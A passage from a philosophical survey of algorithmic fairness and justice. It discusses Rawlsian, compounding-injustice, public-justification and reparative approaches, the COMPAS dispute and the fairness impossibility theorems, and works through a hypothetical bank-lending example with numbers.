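Himmelreich and Lim point out that a structural explanation shows how a disadvantage arose but not whether it is unjust. That takes a theory of justice. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, supplies one by extending Rawls's:

1. Principles of distributive justice apply to the basic structure of society, which is the way its main institutions fit together and divide rights and advantages.
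2. These institutions consist of people and technology working together.
3. AI increasingly shapes some of them, including bail, policing, welfare and credit.
4. So the principles apply to AI that has this role.

The last step relies on two reasons that Rawls gave for regulating the basic structure. The first is background justice. Transactions that are each acceptable can, over time, add up to inequality so great that some people must take whatever terms the rich offer. A just society needs institutions that counteract this tendency, and Gabriel argues that algorithms for credit, insurance and social services now influence whether it happens. The second reason is that the basic structure profoundly affects people's prospects from the start, and so do many AI systems. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who points out that an engineer's study of a bridge doesn't affect the bridge,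 whereas a lender who labels a borrower a risk and charges him more makes him more likely to default.

Gabriel derives four standards. The first, publicity, requires that citizens be able to know how the institutions that shape their lives work, and to accept the reasons for them despite their moral disagreements. Developers therefore have to test their systems and explain the results in plain language, and an organisation's private goals cannot justify a system with a public role. This standard also limits the pursuit of social justice, because a bank could not defend an affirmative algorithm just by citing its directors' views about race. The second standard protects basic liberties. It rules out software that applies an institution's rules unevenly, as a prejudiced official would, and Gabriel thinks it may now include a right to privacy.

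The third standard, fair equality of opportunity, requires that people of similar ability have roughly equal prospects whatever their race, sex or class at birth. The bank must therefore do more than avoid discriminating when it makes a decision. Gabriel wants such tools to counteract bias in the wider society. The fourth is Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. A system that leaves this group worse off than before fails the standard, however efficient it is. To meet it fully, a system must do as much for them as any alternative design would.

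These standards can lead to different lending decisions. Fair equality of opportunity favours minority applicants who would have had better credit records if they had gone to better schools. The difference principle favours the poorest borrowers of any ethnicity, but could count against lending to them if, like Mandy, they would end up in debt. Gabriel mentions another possible conflict, between treating individuals consistently and giving groups similar outcomes.

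Gabriel also responds to Hedden's view that taxes and other policies should correct injustice. Some opportunities to prevent inequality exist only while people are designing a system, and a later payment may not restore the self-respect of someone the system has demeaned.

The argument is weakest where it infers what each part of society's basic structure must do from what the whole must do. A society could satisfy Rawls's principles even if its lending algorithms did nothing for the worst-off, provided its schools and taxes did enough. Kong reports that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think Rawls's kind of equal opportunity applies mainly to basic institutions such as education. For machine learning, they prefer a more modest kind, in which decision-makers discount differences in qualifications that past injustice has caused. Gabriel himself finds the case for applying the principles outside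 the basic structure inconclusive, though he thinks AI systems outside it must still be compatible with just institutions.

### Holding the effects of a wrong against its victim

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that if an action would compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason against doing it, though other reasons can outweigh it. This principle doesn't rely on a duty to build a just society or to compensate victims. A bank that rejects both duties could still have a reason to lend to a victim of past injustice if refusing would compound that injustice.

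In Hellman's first case, Amy is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that prices by risk will charge her more, even if she leaves her abuser, because women who leave are especially likely to be killed. Hellman thinks the insurer compounds the injustice because it takes the abuse as its reason for charging Amy more and adds a financial harm to the physical and emotional ones.

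Most lenders and employers do not look for victims in this way, so Hellman extends the first condition to cover the immediate effects of an injustice. For example, Aliyah went to a bad school because officials divided funding unjustly, and an employer turns her down because she lacks skills. The employer is less responsible for her position than the state is, but it chose its hiring criteria knowing that schools were unequal. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, a report of a talk by Hellman, describes a similar case as indirect compounding. A lender refuses a woman because her income is low, and her income is low because employers pay women less.

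More data may not help. Darnell earns little because employers discriminate against Black applicants. His lender realises that relying on income disadvantages people like him, so it switches to credit history, health and marital status. Hellman thinks the new method may compound the same injustice. Low pay can also damage a person's credit and health. Hellman expects that as companies correct data that injustice has made inaccurate, more of the remaining problem will lie in accurate data.

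Under her principle, a designer should find out where the predictive features came from and count the answer as one consideration among others. This is a much smaller task than remaking society, but a bank may still lack the information to do it. A missed card payment may result from bad schooling that led to a bad job, or from carelessness, and the credit file looks the same in either case. It is also unclear how many steps can separate an "immediate" effect from the original wrong.

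In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) thinks the main problem is a decision's future effects rather than the history behind it. The argument is that inequality does special damage when it follows lines such as race and sex, and that accurate selection for merit reproduces this kind of inequality. Eidelson uses "merit" to mean whatever qualities serve the purpose of the position, so the argument does not depend on doubts about merit. It would hold even if an omniscient employer hired the people who would do the job best, as long as they were disproportionately white and male.

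Three mechanisms support the first premise. When a visible trait is correlated with skills, employers use the trait to judge applicants. Members of the disadvantaged group then have less reason to acquire the skills, which strengthens the correlation. Segregation makes this worse, because people get help and information from neighbours and relatives who are disadvantaged too. Finally, stigma leads others to interpret ambiguous evidence against the group and to feel less sympathy for its members. A society with equally large inequalities that did not follow race would avoid much of this.

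Hellman and Eidelson would sometimes favour different loan applicants. Suppose two people have equally poor credit records. One belongs to the minority but arrived recently from a country where nobody had wronged her. The other belongs to the majority and went to a school that officials had unjustly underfunded. Hellman's principle gives the bank a reason to lend to the majority applicant, while Eidelson's argument gives it a reason to lend to the minority applicant.

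Cases like these prompt the objection that group membership is a crude guide to who was wronged. This objection is serious for anyone who defends an affirmative algorithm as compensation. It does not refute Eidelson, who wants to break up a pattern and can accept that some beneficiaries suffered no wrong. But the bank would then have to tell the second applicant that it refused him to help break up the pattern, and he may not think that a good enough reason.

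Eidelson's argument also does not require a less accurate model. Eidelson cites Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue that decision-makers who care about the make-up of the selected group should keep the best predictor and change how they use it. Hedden and Eidelson could therefore agree on how to build the bank's scoring model and disagree only about which applicants should get loans.

Lazar and Stone, by contrast, let injustice affect the standard for a model's predictions. *Evidence Without Injustice* describes them as holding that the same gap in a model's performance is more troubling in a society that has treated the disadvantaged group worse, and more troubling if injustice caused the gap than if people's chosen ways of life did. A designer who follows their view has to work harder to close gaps where the injustice is deeper. But their principle requires nothing more of her once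 the model performs equally well for both groups, even if the bank still refuses most minority applicants.

### Would the evidence hold in a just world?

*Evidence Without Injustice* compares two crime-tracking algorithms that tell the police where to go. One uses records of past crime to predict where crimes will happen and sends extra patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly over the city. When somebody reports a violent crime, it scans nearby footage and sends officers to the scene. Both systems send more police to minority neighbourhoods and expose innocent residents to searches and violence. Both therefore compound injustice, so Hellman's principle cannot distinguish between them. Lazar and Stone's principle cannot either, because both systems operate in the same unjust society.

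The paper's own explanation of why the first system seems less fair is that the crime records are good evidence only because of injustice. Its test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the unjust mechanism.
4. Consider whether the evidence would still support the prediction there.

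Records of where crimes happened fail the test of whether evidence would still be useful in a just society. They predict crime because redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority districts, led to segregation, then to poor schools, few jobs, concentrated poverty and more crime. Without redlining and segregation, the locations of last year's crimes would probably be much less useful for predicting the next ones. Camera footage passes the test because it would still show who was at the scene. Forecasts of pickpocketing at a busy station also pass, because crowds would attract thieves in a just society too.

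If evidence fails the test, that is a reason for caution when people would use the prediction to punish or to withhold something, but a further reason to act when they would use it to help. Suppose patients with unstable housing do badly on a drug because they miss appointments or cannot store it properly. That is a bad reason to refuse them the drug but a good reason to offer them transport and housing assistance. By contrast, if diabetes makes a drug less effective in the body, the evidence passes the test, even though injustice may have made diabetes more common in the patient's community.

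One might object that nobody can observe a world without redlining. The paper replies that reasonable confidence about such a world is enough, and that some cases are easy to judge. For example, eyewitnesses would still be useful in a just society, while postal codes would probably no longer predict who repays a loan.

The test may help the applicants in Bank Loan less than this suggests. Postal codes fail the test, but income seems to pass it, because people with little money would find it harder to repay in any society. If so, a bank could drop postal codes, keep most of its algorithm and still reject minority applicants more often. Hellman and Eidelson would both still see a reason to lend to them.

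### Changing what surrounds the decision

All of these arguments concern how to treat an individual applicant. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) thinks this focus is too narrow. He distinguishes formal algorithmic fairness, which involves judging each decision by itself and treating like cases alike, from substantive algorithmic fairness, which involves judging whether an algorithm helps reduce social hierarchies.

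To show the limits of the formal approach, Green imagines a tool that predicts perfectly which defendants will reoffend. Because it makes no errors, it satisfies both calibration and equal error rates. But courts that relied on it would jail a larger share of Black defendants, because past and present discrimination has put more Black people in conditions that lead to crime. In Green's view, such a system would look fair while punishing Black communities for the discrimination they have suffered.

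Green then argues that the conflict between fairness measures becomes a serious problem only when a disadvantaged group has the predicted trait more often and the institution punishes people who have the trait or denies them benefits. Reformers can address either condition. His "relational response" reduces the difference between groups, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing, or by repealing laws that made minorities' behaviour criminal. His "structural response" lowers the stakes of the decision. Courts could detain fewer people or offer support to those at high risk. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no increase in reoffending.

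A designer who follows Green first diagnoses the inequality, then looks for reforms, and only then considers whether software would help. Often it would not, but algorithms can help clear old criminal records, direct assistance to defendants who would otherwise go to jail, and get people welfare or affordable housing. If the data do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not worsen one, Green thinks the ordinary formal methods are appropriate.

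Green does not dispute the impossibility result and accepts that nobody can satisfy every definition of fairness when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society. The relational response would eventually remove unequal base rates, one of the conditions that the theorem depends on. The structural response leaves the conflict between definitions in place but makes it matter less. Neither helps a judge decide what to do now with a defendant whose risk score is high. Green has shown that reformers can do more than choose a measure, which is valuable, but people will still have to choose measures during the reforms, which may take decades.

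Green also acknowledges that his method gives no precise plan, that people disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and that those who benefit from a hierarchy will resist. Well-intentioned reforms can also fall short. Risk scores have not increased pretrial releases as much as people expected, largely because judges responded to them in punitive and racially biased ways. This is strong evidence that designers may not know what effects their systems will have once other people use them.

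### Algorithmic reparation

In *Algorithmic reparation* (2021), the sociologist Davis, with Apryl Williams and Michael Yang, proposes replacing fairness with redress. They criticise what they call algorithmic idealism, the belief that good enough data and precise enough mathematics will reveal who deserves what. They think it fails because society is not a meritocracy. A reparative designer starts from race, sex and class instead of removing them from a model, because these categories have shaped people's opportunities. The designer also accepts that computing may be the wrong tool, and treats any technical fix as a small part of a solution led by the community.

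Davis's case rests partly on the claim that bias persists even though fairness research has had talent, money and prestige. This is weak evidence on its own, because companies may be ignoring the research, or bias might be worse without it. The point about meritocracy is stronger because it explains why accurate data would not be enough.

Davis's concept of reparation also covers more than strictly reparative algorithms, since it would include affirmative ones. The objection that group membership is a crude criterion applies fully here, because redress is supposed to go to those who were harmed. A bank could answer it in part by using more direct evidence of harm, such as whether an applicant's family lived in a district where banks had refused mortgages.

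AI developers do not often repair even the harm their own systems have caused. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify what happened after 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI failures and controversies.

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging the harm | 54% |
| Establishing who was responsible | 47% |
| Reform, such as a change of law or policy | 28% |
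| Any remedy | 15% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

The database relies largely on news reports, so it probably misses private settlements and unpublicized fixes, and its incidents include many harms besides discrimination. But repair is comparatively easy in these cases, since the harm is recent and it is often obvious who caused it. A company that pays nobody in such a case is unlikely to volunteer to repair the effects of segregation.

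A small project in India is an example of repair during data creation. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) studies Tattle, an organisation that builds datasets on online abuse. Developers have neglected Indian languages, so filters had almost no slur lists in those languages to use. Tattle invited activists, journalists, social workers and others who knew the abuse first-hand to write and label the data. They helped compile more than 650 slurs in four languages, and 23 contributors wrote Hindi prompts for testing the safety of language models.

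The study draws on the philosopher Margaret Walker, who holds that repair cannot undo a wrong, and that the people responsible must acknowledge the wrong and accept that they owe the victims repair as a matter of justice. Tattle's difficulties were more practical. Once it regarded contributors as experts, a minimum or living wage no longer seemed the right standard, so it had to work out what to pay them. It also had to decide how much say they should have over the datasets afterwards. Davis's proposal raises the same questions about money and control, which changing a model's objective would not answer.

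### How talk of bias and talk of justice can both excuse inaction

Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, support the move from bias to justice but warn that builders can use either word to avoid accountability. They first criticize the neutral definition of bias as any deviation from a standard, which Danks has defended both with Fazelpour and with Alex London. If every system is biased in some sense, a company can treat people who demand an unbiased one as if they were asking for the impossible. Yet those people usually mean that they want an end to racism or sexism, and they can be right about that without understanding statistics.

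Careful analysis of where a bias comes from can shift attention from the choices of the people who built a system to the state of society. In 2022 Prisma Labs added a feature to its app Lensa that turned users' photographs into digital portraits. It showed one reporter's male colleagues as astronauts and warriors, but showed her, an Asian woman, topless or in skimpy clothes. Prisma explained that the underlying model reflected human biases because it had learned from unfiltered internet content. Edenberg and Wood accept that the internet is full of such images, but they argue that people chose to train a model on them and could have predicted the result.

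Philosophers disagree about what people should have equal amounts of and how to measure it, and a company can cite this disagreement as a reason to delay action. Edenberg and Wood respond by drawing on Rawls's idea that people with different theories of justice share some firm convictions, such as that racial discrimination is wrong, and that a theory that can't explain those convictions needs revision. AI developers can therefore act on clear injustices before philosophers agree on a theory. Edenberg and Wood want developers to consult the groups at risk before release and audit their systems regularly. They also suggest that a regulator might require proof of safety and fairness before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines before they are sold.

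This is convincing about Lensa, where hardly anyone would defend the portraits. Shared convictions help much less in Bank Loan, because people who agree that discrimination in schools and jobs was wrong can still disagree about whether a bank must lend to someone whom that discrimination has made less likely to repay.

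## Who is entitled to choose the aim

Being right about what justice requires does not by itself give anyone authority over other people. Even if the bank in Bank Loan ought to lend more to the minority, a regulator, a campaign group or an engineer may have no right to make it do so over the objections of people who disagree.

Gabriel treats this question as the central difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everybody by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who do not accept it. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair.

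A review of 84 codes of AI ethics reported convergence on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but this agreement cannot settle which of the two aims to choose. As Gabriel observes, people who agree that AI should be fair may disagree about whether fairness concerns only processes, so that systems should be free of harmful bias, or also outcomes, including who gains and who loses from the technology. That is almost the same disagreement as the one between the two aims.

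### The argument from public justification

Muralidharan and colleagues think that much talk of algorithmic bias imposes a contested view of justice on others. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To call an algorithm biased, in the normative sense, is to demand that somebody improve it, restrict its use or compensate the people it harms.
2. People may back a moral demand with power only if no one could reasonably disagree with it.
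3. The dominant accounts of bias assume that justice requires equality, and that any action that contributes causally to an injustice is wrong.
4. People can reasonably disagree with both assumptions.
5. So nobody may use power to impose those accounts on others.

The second step comes from *Institutional Review Boards and Public Justification*, an earlier paper by Muralidharan and Schaefer about the committees that approve or reject research on ethical grounds. Muralidharan and colleagues apply this step beyond committees and laws to official guidelines, activism, social media pile-ons and even cornering a chief executive in a restaurant to harangue her about her company's algorithm. They exempt discussion in a philosophy classroom and a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use.

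They defend the step by asking what makes the other person comply with a demand. If she disagrees only because she has reasoned badly or lacks some evidence, the person making the demand is reminding her of moral reasons that apply to her anyway. If she would still disagree after reasoning flawlessly, that person is substituting their will for hers and failing to treat her as a moral equal.

Muralidharan and colleagues call a disagreement reasonable if it is epistemically rational, would persist even if both people reasoned flawlessly, and is between people who have comparably good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality. Many political disputes do not meet this definition. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that some vaccine mandates, some carbon taxes and the teaching of evolution are publicly justifiable, because opponents must have made a mistake or missed some crucial evidence.

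According to the paper, disputes about equality do qualify. A utilitarian can regard everyone as having equal moral worth and still accept large gaps in well-being. Egalitarians have to say that it is good in some way to make the better-off worse off even when nobody gains. The paper uses Taylor Swift as a counterexample to the assumption about causal contribution. She benefits from prejudice against musicians who are not white, thin or heterosexual, and her ticket sales widen an unjust gap. Perhaps the state should tax her profits more, but it is hard to believe that she does wrong by selling tickets.

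When reasonable theories conflict, then, the least demanding one determines what people may demand of each other. Muralidharan and colleagues propose a replacement account, on which an algorithm is biased against a group if and only if:

- it is less accurate for that group than for others;
- its use violates distributive justice by the most permissive of the reasonable standards;
- no one can reasonably deny that the violation came about through its users shirking their responsibilities.

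Their example of software that detects eye disease shows how the account works. Critics are not entitled to call the software biased as it stands because, according to several reasonable theories, its slightly lower accuracy for one ethnic group is not unjust. If it caught only 89 per cent of that group's cases, it would do worse than human graders, who catch 90 per cent, and a doctor who used it on everyone would be giving less than the accepted standard of care. Even a libertarian could object then, because patients legitimately expect that standard and the doctor would be deceiving them.

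### What the account implies for the lender

The three conditions protect the bank in Bank Loan. Its algorithm assesses the chance of repayment accurately, so the first condition is not met unless the algorithm is less accurate for the minority. The second is harder to judge. Libertarians normally accept unequal outcomes, but Muralidharan and colleagues point out that a libertarian may call a gap unjust if some of the richer group's wealth came from slavery or from laws that kept Black people out of markets. The third condition is not met, because people can reasonably deny that a bank neglects its responsibilities by not making up for bad schools.

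A regulator or campaigner therefore may not cite bias to demand that the bank change its algorithm, though the bank may change it voluntarily. They could demand a change if the bank rejected a Black applicant and accepted a white one with an identical risk profile. Muralidharan and colleagues count that as bias, and they dismiss as unreasonable any version of libertarianism under which it is not wrong.

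The first condition is open to question because it implies that a perfectly accurate algorithm can never be biased, however people use it. That settles Bank Loan before anyone has asked about justice or responsibility, yet Hedden and his critics dispute whether accuracy matters that much. Campaigners would not avoid the argument by calling the bank's lending unjust instead of biased, because that is also a moral demand and the second step still applies.

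### Whether the rule favours the status quo

The rule makes it harder to change the bank's practice than to continue it. Critics need a reason that satisfies egalitarians, libertarians and every reasonable person in between, while the bank needs only one reasonable theory that permits the practice. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that few theories are reasonable by their definition, and that libertarianism is sometimes strict. Libertarians who regard taxation as wrongful taking would object to any inequality in how a state agency's algorithm distributes tax revenue. That reply helps with welfare payments but does little for people who want a loan from a private bank.

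Garofalo's *How to Not Go All-In on Public Justification* reports that many philosophers reject the strict requirement and treat public justification as one reason among others in favour of a law. On that view, the libertarian's objection would count against making the bank lend more, but the benefit of narrowing the wealth gap could outweigh it. The requirement may also fail its own test. Telling regulators and activists when they may call an algorithm biased looks like a moral demand of the kind the requirement restricts, and somebody who reasons flawlessly might reject the requirement.

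Another approach is to weigh the theories instead of following the least demanding one. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which multiplies the value each moral theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds the results. Suppose a regulator gives a probability of 0.4 to a theory on which making the bank lend more is worth 10, and 0.6 to a theory on which it is worth −5. The total is 4 − 3 = 1, so by this rule she should make the bank lend more, even though she thinks doing so is probably wrong. A colleague who gives the two theories probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 gets 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so he should not. Gabriel objects that users of a similar method still have to convince people whose probabilities differ from theirs.

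The bank also exercises power, and its refusals need justifying too. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) says that a bank accountable to a rejected applicant must give her a justification and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. The bank could justify any refusal by standards it chose itself, but an applicant who chose the standards could veto even the most accurate and responsible system. Binns therefore proposes that the bank justify its system by moral and factual standards that all reasonable people could accept. These standards also limit which complaints applicants can make. For example, a tenant who used to benefit from landlords' religious prejudice would have no valid complaint if developers removed its effects from a tenant-scoring system.

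The same ideal thus leads Muralidharan and colleagues to ask the critic to justify her demand to the bank, and Binns to ask the bank to justify its refusal to the applicant. Binns also suggests that the principles everyone can share might include equality of opportunity and a just distribution of income and wealth. The applicant could then appeal to those principles too, though people disagree about which distribution is just.

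In Bank Loan, the bank could meet part of Binns's burden, because almost everybody accepts that the chance of repayment is relevant to a loan. It would struggle to show that no reasonable person could object to counting the effects of discrimination against the people who suffered it. But the applicants passed over by an affirmative algorithm would have reasonable objections too. The bank has to adopt some policy, and a test that neither policy can pass gives it no basis for choosing between them. The least-demanding rule does not justify preferring the present policy, so that preference needs a separate defence.

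### Whether private firms have to meet the same standard

In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt state the principle as a limit on governments, which may act only in ways they can justify to all reasonable people. This version applies to a law that requires banks to lend more, but not to a bank that chooses to lend more. Binns accepts that people may hold elected governments to stricter standards than companies, but notes that companies often have to justify themselves by publicly acceptable principles too.

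The philosopher Alex John London gives a reason to include banks in *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation* (2024). He thinks justice concerns the institutions that determine whether people have real freedom to form and pursue a plan of life, and some of these are private. In his view, disparities that AI causes in lending are unjust even if they are unrelated to past oppression. Gabriel also argues in his 2022 essay that AI systems that play such a role must be publicly justified. Social media is a precedent. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), private companies that moderated content exercised a power that people experienced as nearly public, and the platforms' usefulness did not make that power legitimate.

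These arguments make it difficult to exempt a bank merely because it is private, and they weaken the exemption for the chief executive. Withdrawing a faulty product mostly restricts her own company, whereas changing who gets loans leaves some applicants worse off. Still, a bank may owe people a justification without owing them repair. London divides responsibility among many parties. When an invention puts people out of work, for example, the inventor shares responsibility for supporting them with government and civil society. He would use incentives to bring companies' interests closer to justice.

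### Ways of choosing under disagreement

Gabriel's 2020 paper considers three fair ways to choose principles for AI, which would probably not favour the same aim. The first is to look for principles that people endorse for different reasons, such as human rights, known as an overlapping consensus. Agreement is widest on duties not to harm people and much narrower on duties to provide for them, so this method tends to favour avoiding bias over advancing social justice. The second is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they would oppose large gaps between AI's winners and losers, which tends to favour advancing social justice. The third is to vote, and the result depends on the voters. The choice of procedure can therefore largely determine the aim. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle*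 (2025) that AI should follow whatever principles emerge from fair processes, but people who want different results have a motive to disagree about which processes are fair.

Citizens can endorse legislation through their votes, which Gabriel thinks can make principles binding in a way that good arguments alone cannot. A law also applies to every lender, so a bank that follows it does not lose business to less scrupulous rivals. But a strict believer in public justification would object that winning a vote does not make a demand acceptable to the losers. Majorities can also neglect the people who need protection. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system can reflect majority values while seriously burdening minorities. Binns adds that legislators cannot foresee everything a system will do, so he wants companies to account for particular systems as well as obey general laws.

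Professional standards work best where a profession already has a clear duty to the people it serves. Doctors must promote the interests of each patient, and the eye-disease software can be measured against the performance of human graders. Lenders have a much weaker duty to applicants. Their profession could require a bank to check its scores for accuracy in every group, but a standard based on what lenders already expect of each other is unlikely to require banks to repair past injustice.

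An organisation that deploys an AI system may get the missing authority from its mandate. If a government founded a development bank to widen home ownership among a dispossessed minority, the bank's managers could defend an affirmative algorithm as part of their job. The managers of an ordinary commercial bank would find that harder. In either case the mandate comes from founders, voters or shareholders, and rejected applicants may have had no say in it.

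Participation would give the people an AI system judges a say in choosing its aim. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 18 people who had no background in AI and played the role of people judged by a credit-rating model. Each person spent an hour with a researcher, using an interactive tool that explained eight measures of fairness, and ranked their favourite three. The researchers then formed three teams of six, putting people with similar preferences in different teams, and asked each team to agree unanimously on a standard, though one person missed the team session.

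| Measure | People who ranked it first |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates among people alike in relevant respects, such as employment, savings and credit history | 7 |
| Same decision if the person's protected traits were different | 6 |
| Similar decisions for similar people | 5 |
| Equal true positive rates | 1 |
| Equal error rates | 1 |
| Equal selection rates, equal false positive rates or equal predictive value | 0 |

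The numbers add up to 20 because two people ranked two measures joint first. All three teams compromised by combining the two most popular measures, and one team added the third. The teams had difficulty agreeing. In one, everybody kept their original preferences after hearing the others' reasons, and in another, a few members dominated the discussion.

The algorithm in Bank Loan would probably pass both of the most popular measures, since the gap between the groups disappears among applicants whose finances and education match. One participant pointed out that age can affect a person's employment and credit history, so comparing only people who are alike in those respects is not fair. The exercise gives only a little support to the bias-avoidance aim. It was small, the protected traits were age, gender and foreign-worker status rather than race, and nobody could choose to give priority to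 victims of past injustice because experts had supplied all eight measures. In a later study, *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) gave 26 people more freedom. Participants considered many features that the law does not protect, and some preferred to design their own measures.

Developers have also tried public participation with language models. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model trained to follow principles drawn from a representative sample of the US public. It was as helpful as a model trained on the developer's standard principles, and less biased in every category tested. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, in which the winning principles govern the model even for users who rejected them. Requiring everyone to agree would avoid that problem, but Steingrüber and Baum worry that people who disagree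 deeply would agree on too little to regulate an AI system, and that anything designers added would again be an imposition.

The remaining possibility is to let users choose. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its designers do not coerce a user who can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, but they may coerce users if everyone has to shop through it. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest keeping several systems with different values available. This could work well for an image generator, where one user may want pictures of doctors to match the proportion of women in the profession and another may want more women. It would help borrowers much less, because the user of a lending algorithm is the bank. An applicant can escape one bank's aim only by finding a lender with a different aim, and there may be none if every lender buys the same credit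 score.

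## One lending decision worked out under different aims

Anyone who chooses the aim of a lending algorithm must also choose how to measure success, and a lender can rarely satisfy all the popular measures at once. Researchers proved this while studying the dispute over COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending.

### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores to later criminal records and counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. These are the results for the 6,150 Black and white defendants in the main comparison:

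| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two middle rows. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the right row to look at was the last one, where the races differ little. Other critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but when the journalists counted only scores of 8 or more as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

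In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) identified a mistake in the data. People who got their scores after 1 April 2014 had not yet had two years in which to reoffend. ProPublica left them out if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one, which added 998 reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent, so the base rates and predictive values in the table are probably too high. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the false negative rates barely change and the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, stay the same.

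A more basic problem is that the base rates measure arrests rather than crimes. Raghavan (2024) notes in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that past arrest data reflect discriminatory practices, including some that are now unconstitutional. Some of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent may be due to how the police behaved.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that unequal error rates like these follow from unequal base rates. Take a group of n people with base rate p. Let t be the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and v the positive predictive value. The model correctly flags pnt people and wrongly flags (1 − p)nf. Since v is the share of flagged people who have the trait, there are (1 − v) ÷ v wrong flags for every correct one:

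(1 − p)f ÷ pt = (1 − v) ÷ v

Solving for the false positive rate gives

f = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × t

If two groups have the same v and t, they can have the same f only if p ÷ (1 − p) is also the same, which means their base rates are equal. The exceptions are a model that never flags anyone wrongly, so that v is 1 and f is 0 in both groups, and a model that catches nobody.

If COMPAS had caught 72 per cent of reoffenders in both groups, and 63 per cent of its flags had been correct in both, the false positive rate would still have been 45 per cent for Black defendants and about 27 per cent for white defendants, given the base rates in the table. Northpointe could have closed that gap only by letting the share of reoffenders caught or the share of correct flags differ between the groups.

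Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, the average score x of people who have the trait is the same in both groups, and so is the average score y of people who lack it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, and therefore p ÷ (1 − p) = y ÷ (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). They also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal, so relaxing the conditions slightly does not remove the conflict.

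Raghavan notes that the same conflict arises in employment, housing and financial services as well as in criminal justice, whether a person or a computer makes the predictions. The theorems do not determine which measure to give up, and Kleinberg and his co-authors make no recommendation.

### Four policies for the same applicants

Invented numbers for Bank Loan show what difference that choice makes. The bank has 1,000 applicants from the majority, group A, and 1,000 from the minority, group B. Its scores are calibrated, and it cannot distinguish between people with the same score.

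| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 |
| Would repay, in total | 700 | 530 |

A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 3. If a borrower's chance of repaying is r, the expected profit on the loan is r − 3(1 − r), or 4r − 3, so the bank breaks even when r is 0.75. On average, the bank gains 0.6 per loan to the top band, but loses 0.6 per loan to the middle band and 2.2 per loan to the bottom band.

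The bank could use one cutoff of 0.75 for everybody. It could instead lend to more people in B until the two groups had equal true positive rates, or until they had equal selection rates. Or it could first support applicants in B's middle band, for example with financial advice and a repayment schedule that fits irregular pay, and then apply the single cutoff. In this example, the support raises their chance of repaying from 0.6 to 0.8. Under all four policies, the bank approves 600 people in A, of whom 540 repay and 60 default.

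| | One cutoff | Equal true positive rates | Equal selection rates | Support, then one cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A and B | 60%, 30% | 60%, 53% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 77%, 51% | 77%, 77% | 77%, 85% | 77%, 86% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 20%, 6% | 20%, 26% | 20%, 32% | 20%, 22% |
| Positive predictive value, A and B | 90%, 90% | 90%, 77% | 90%, 75% | 90%, 85% |
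| Borrowers in B who repay | 270 | 409 | 450 | 510 |
| Borrowers in B who default | 30 | 123 | 150 | 90 |
| Bank's profit | 540 | 401 | 360 | 600, before the cost of support |

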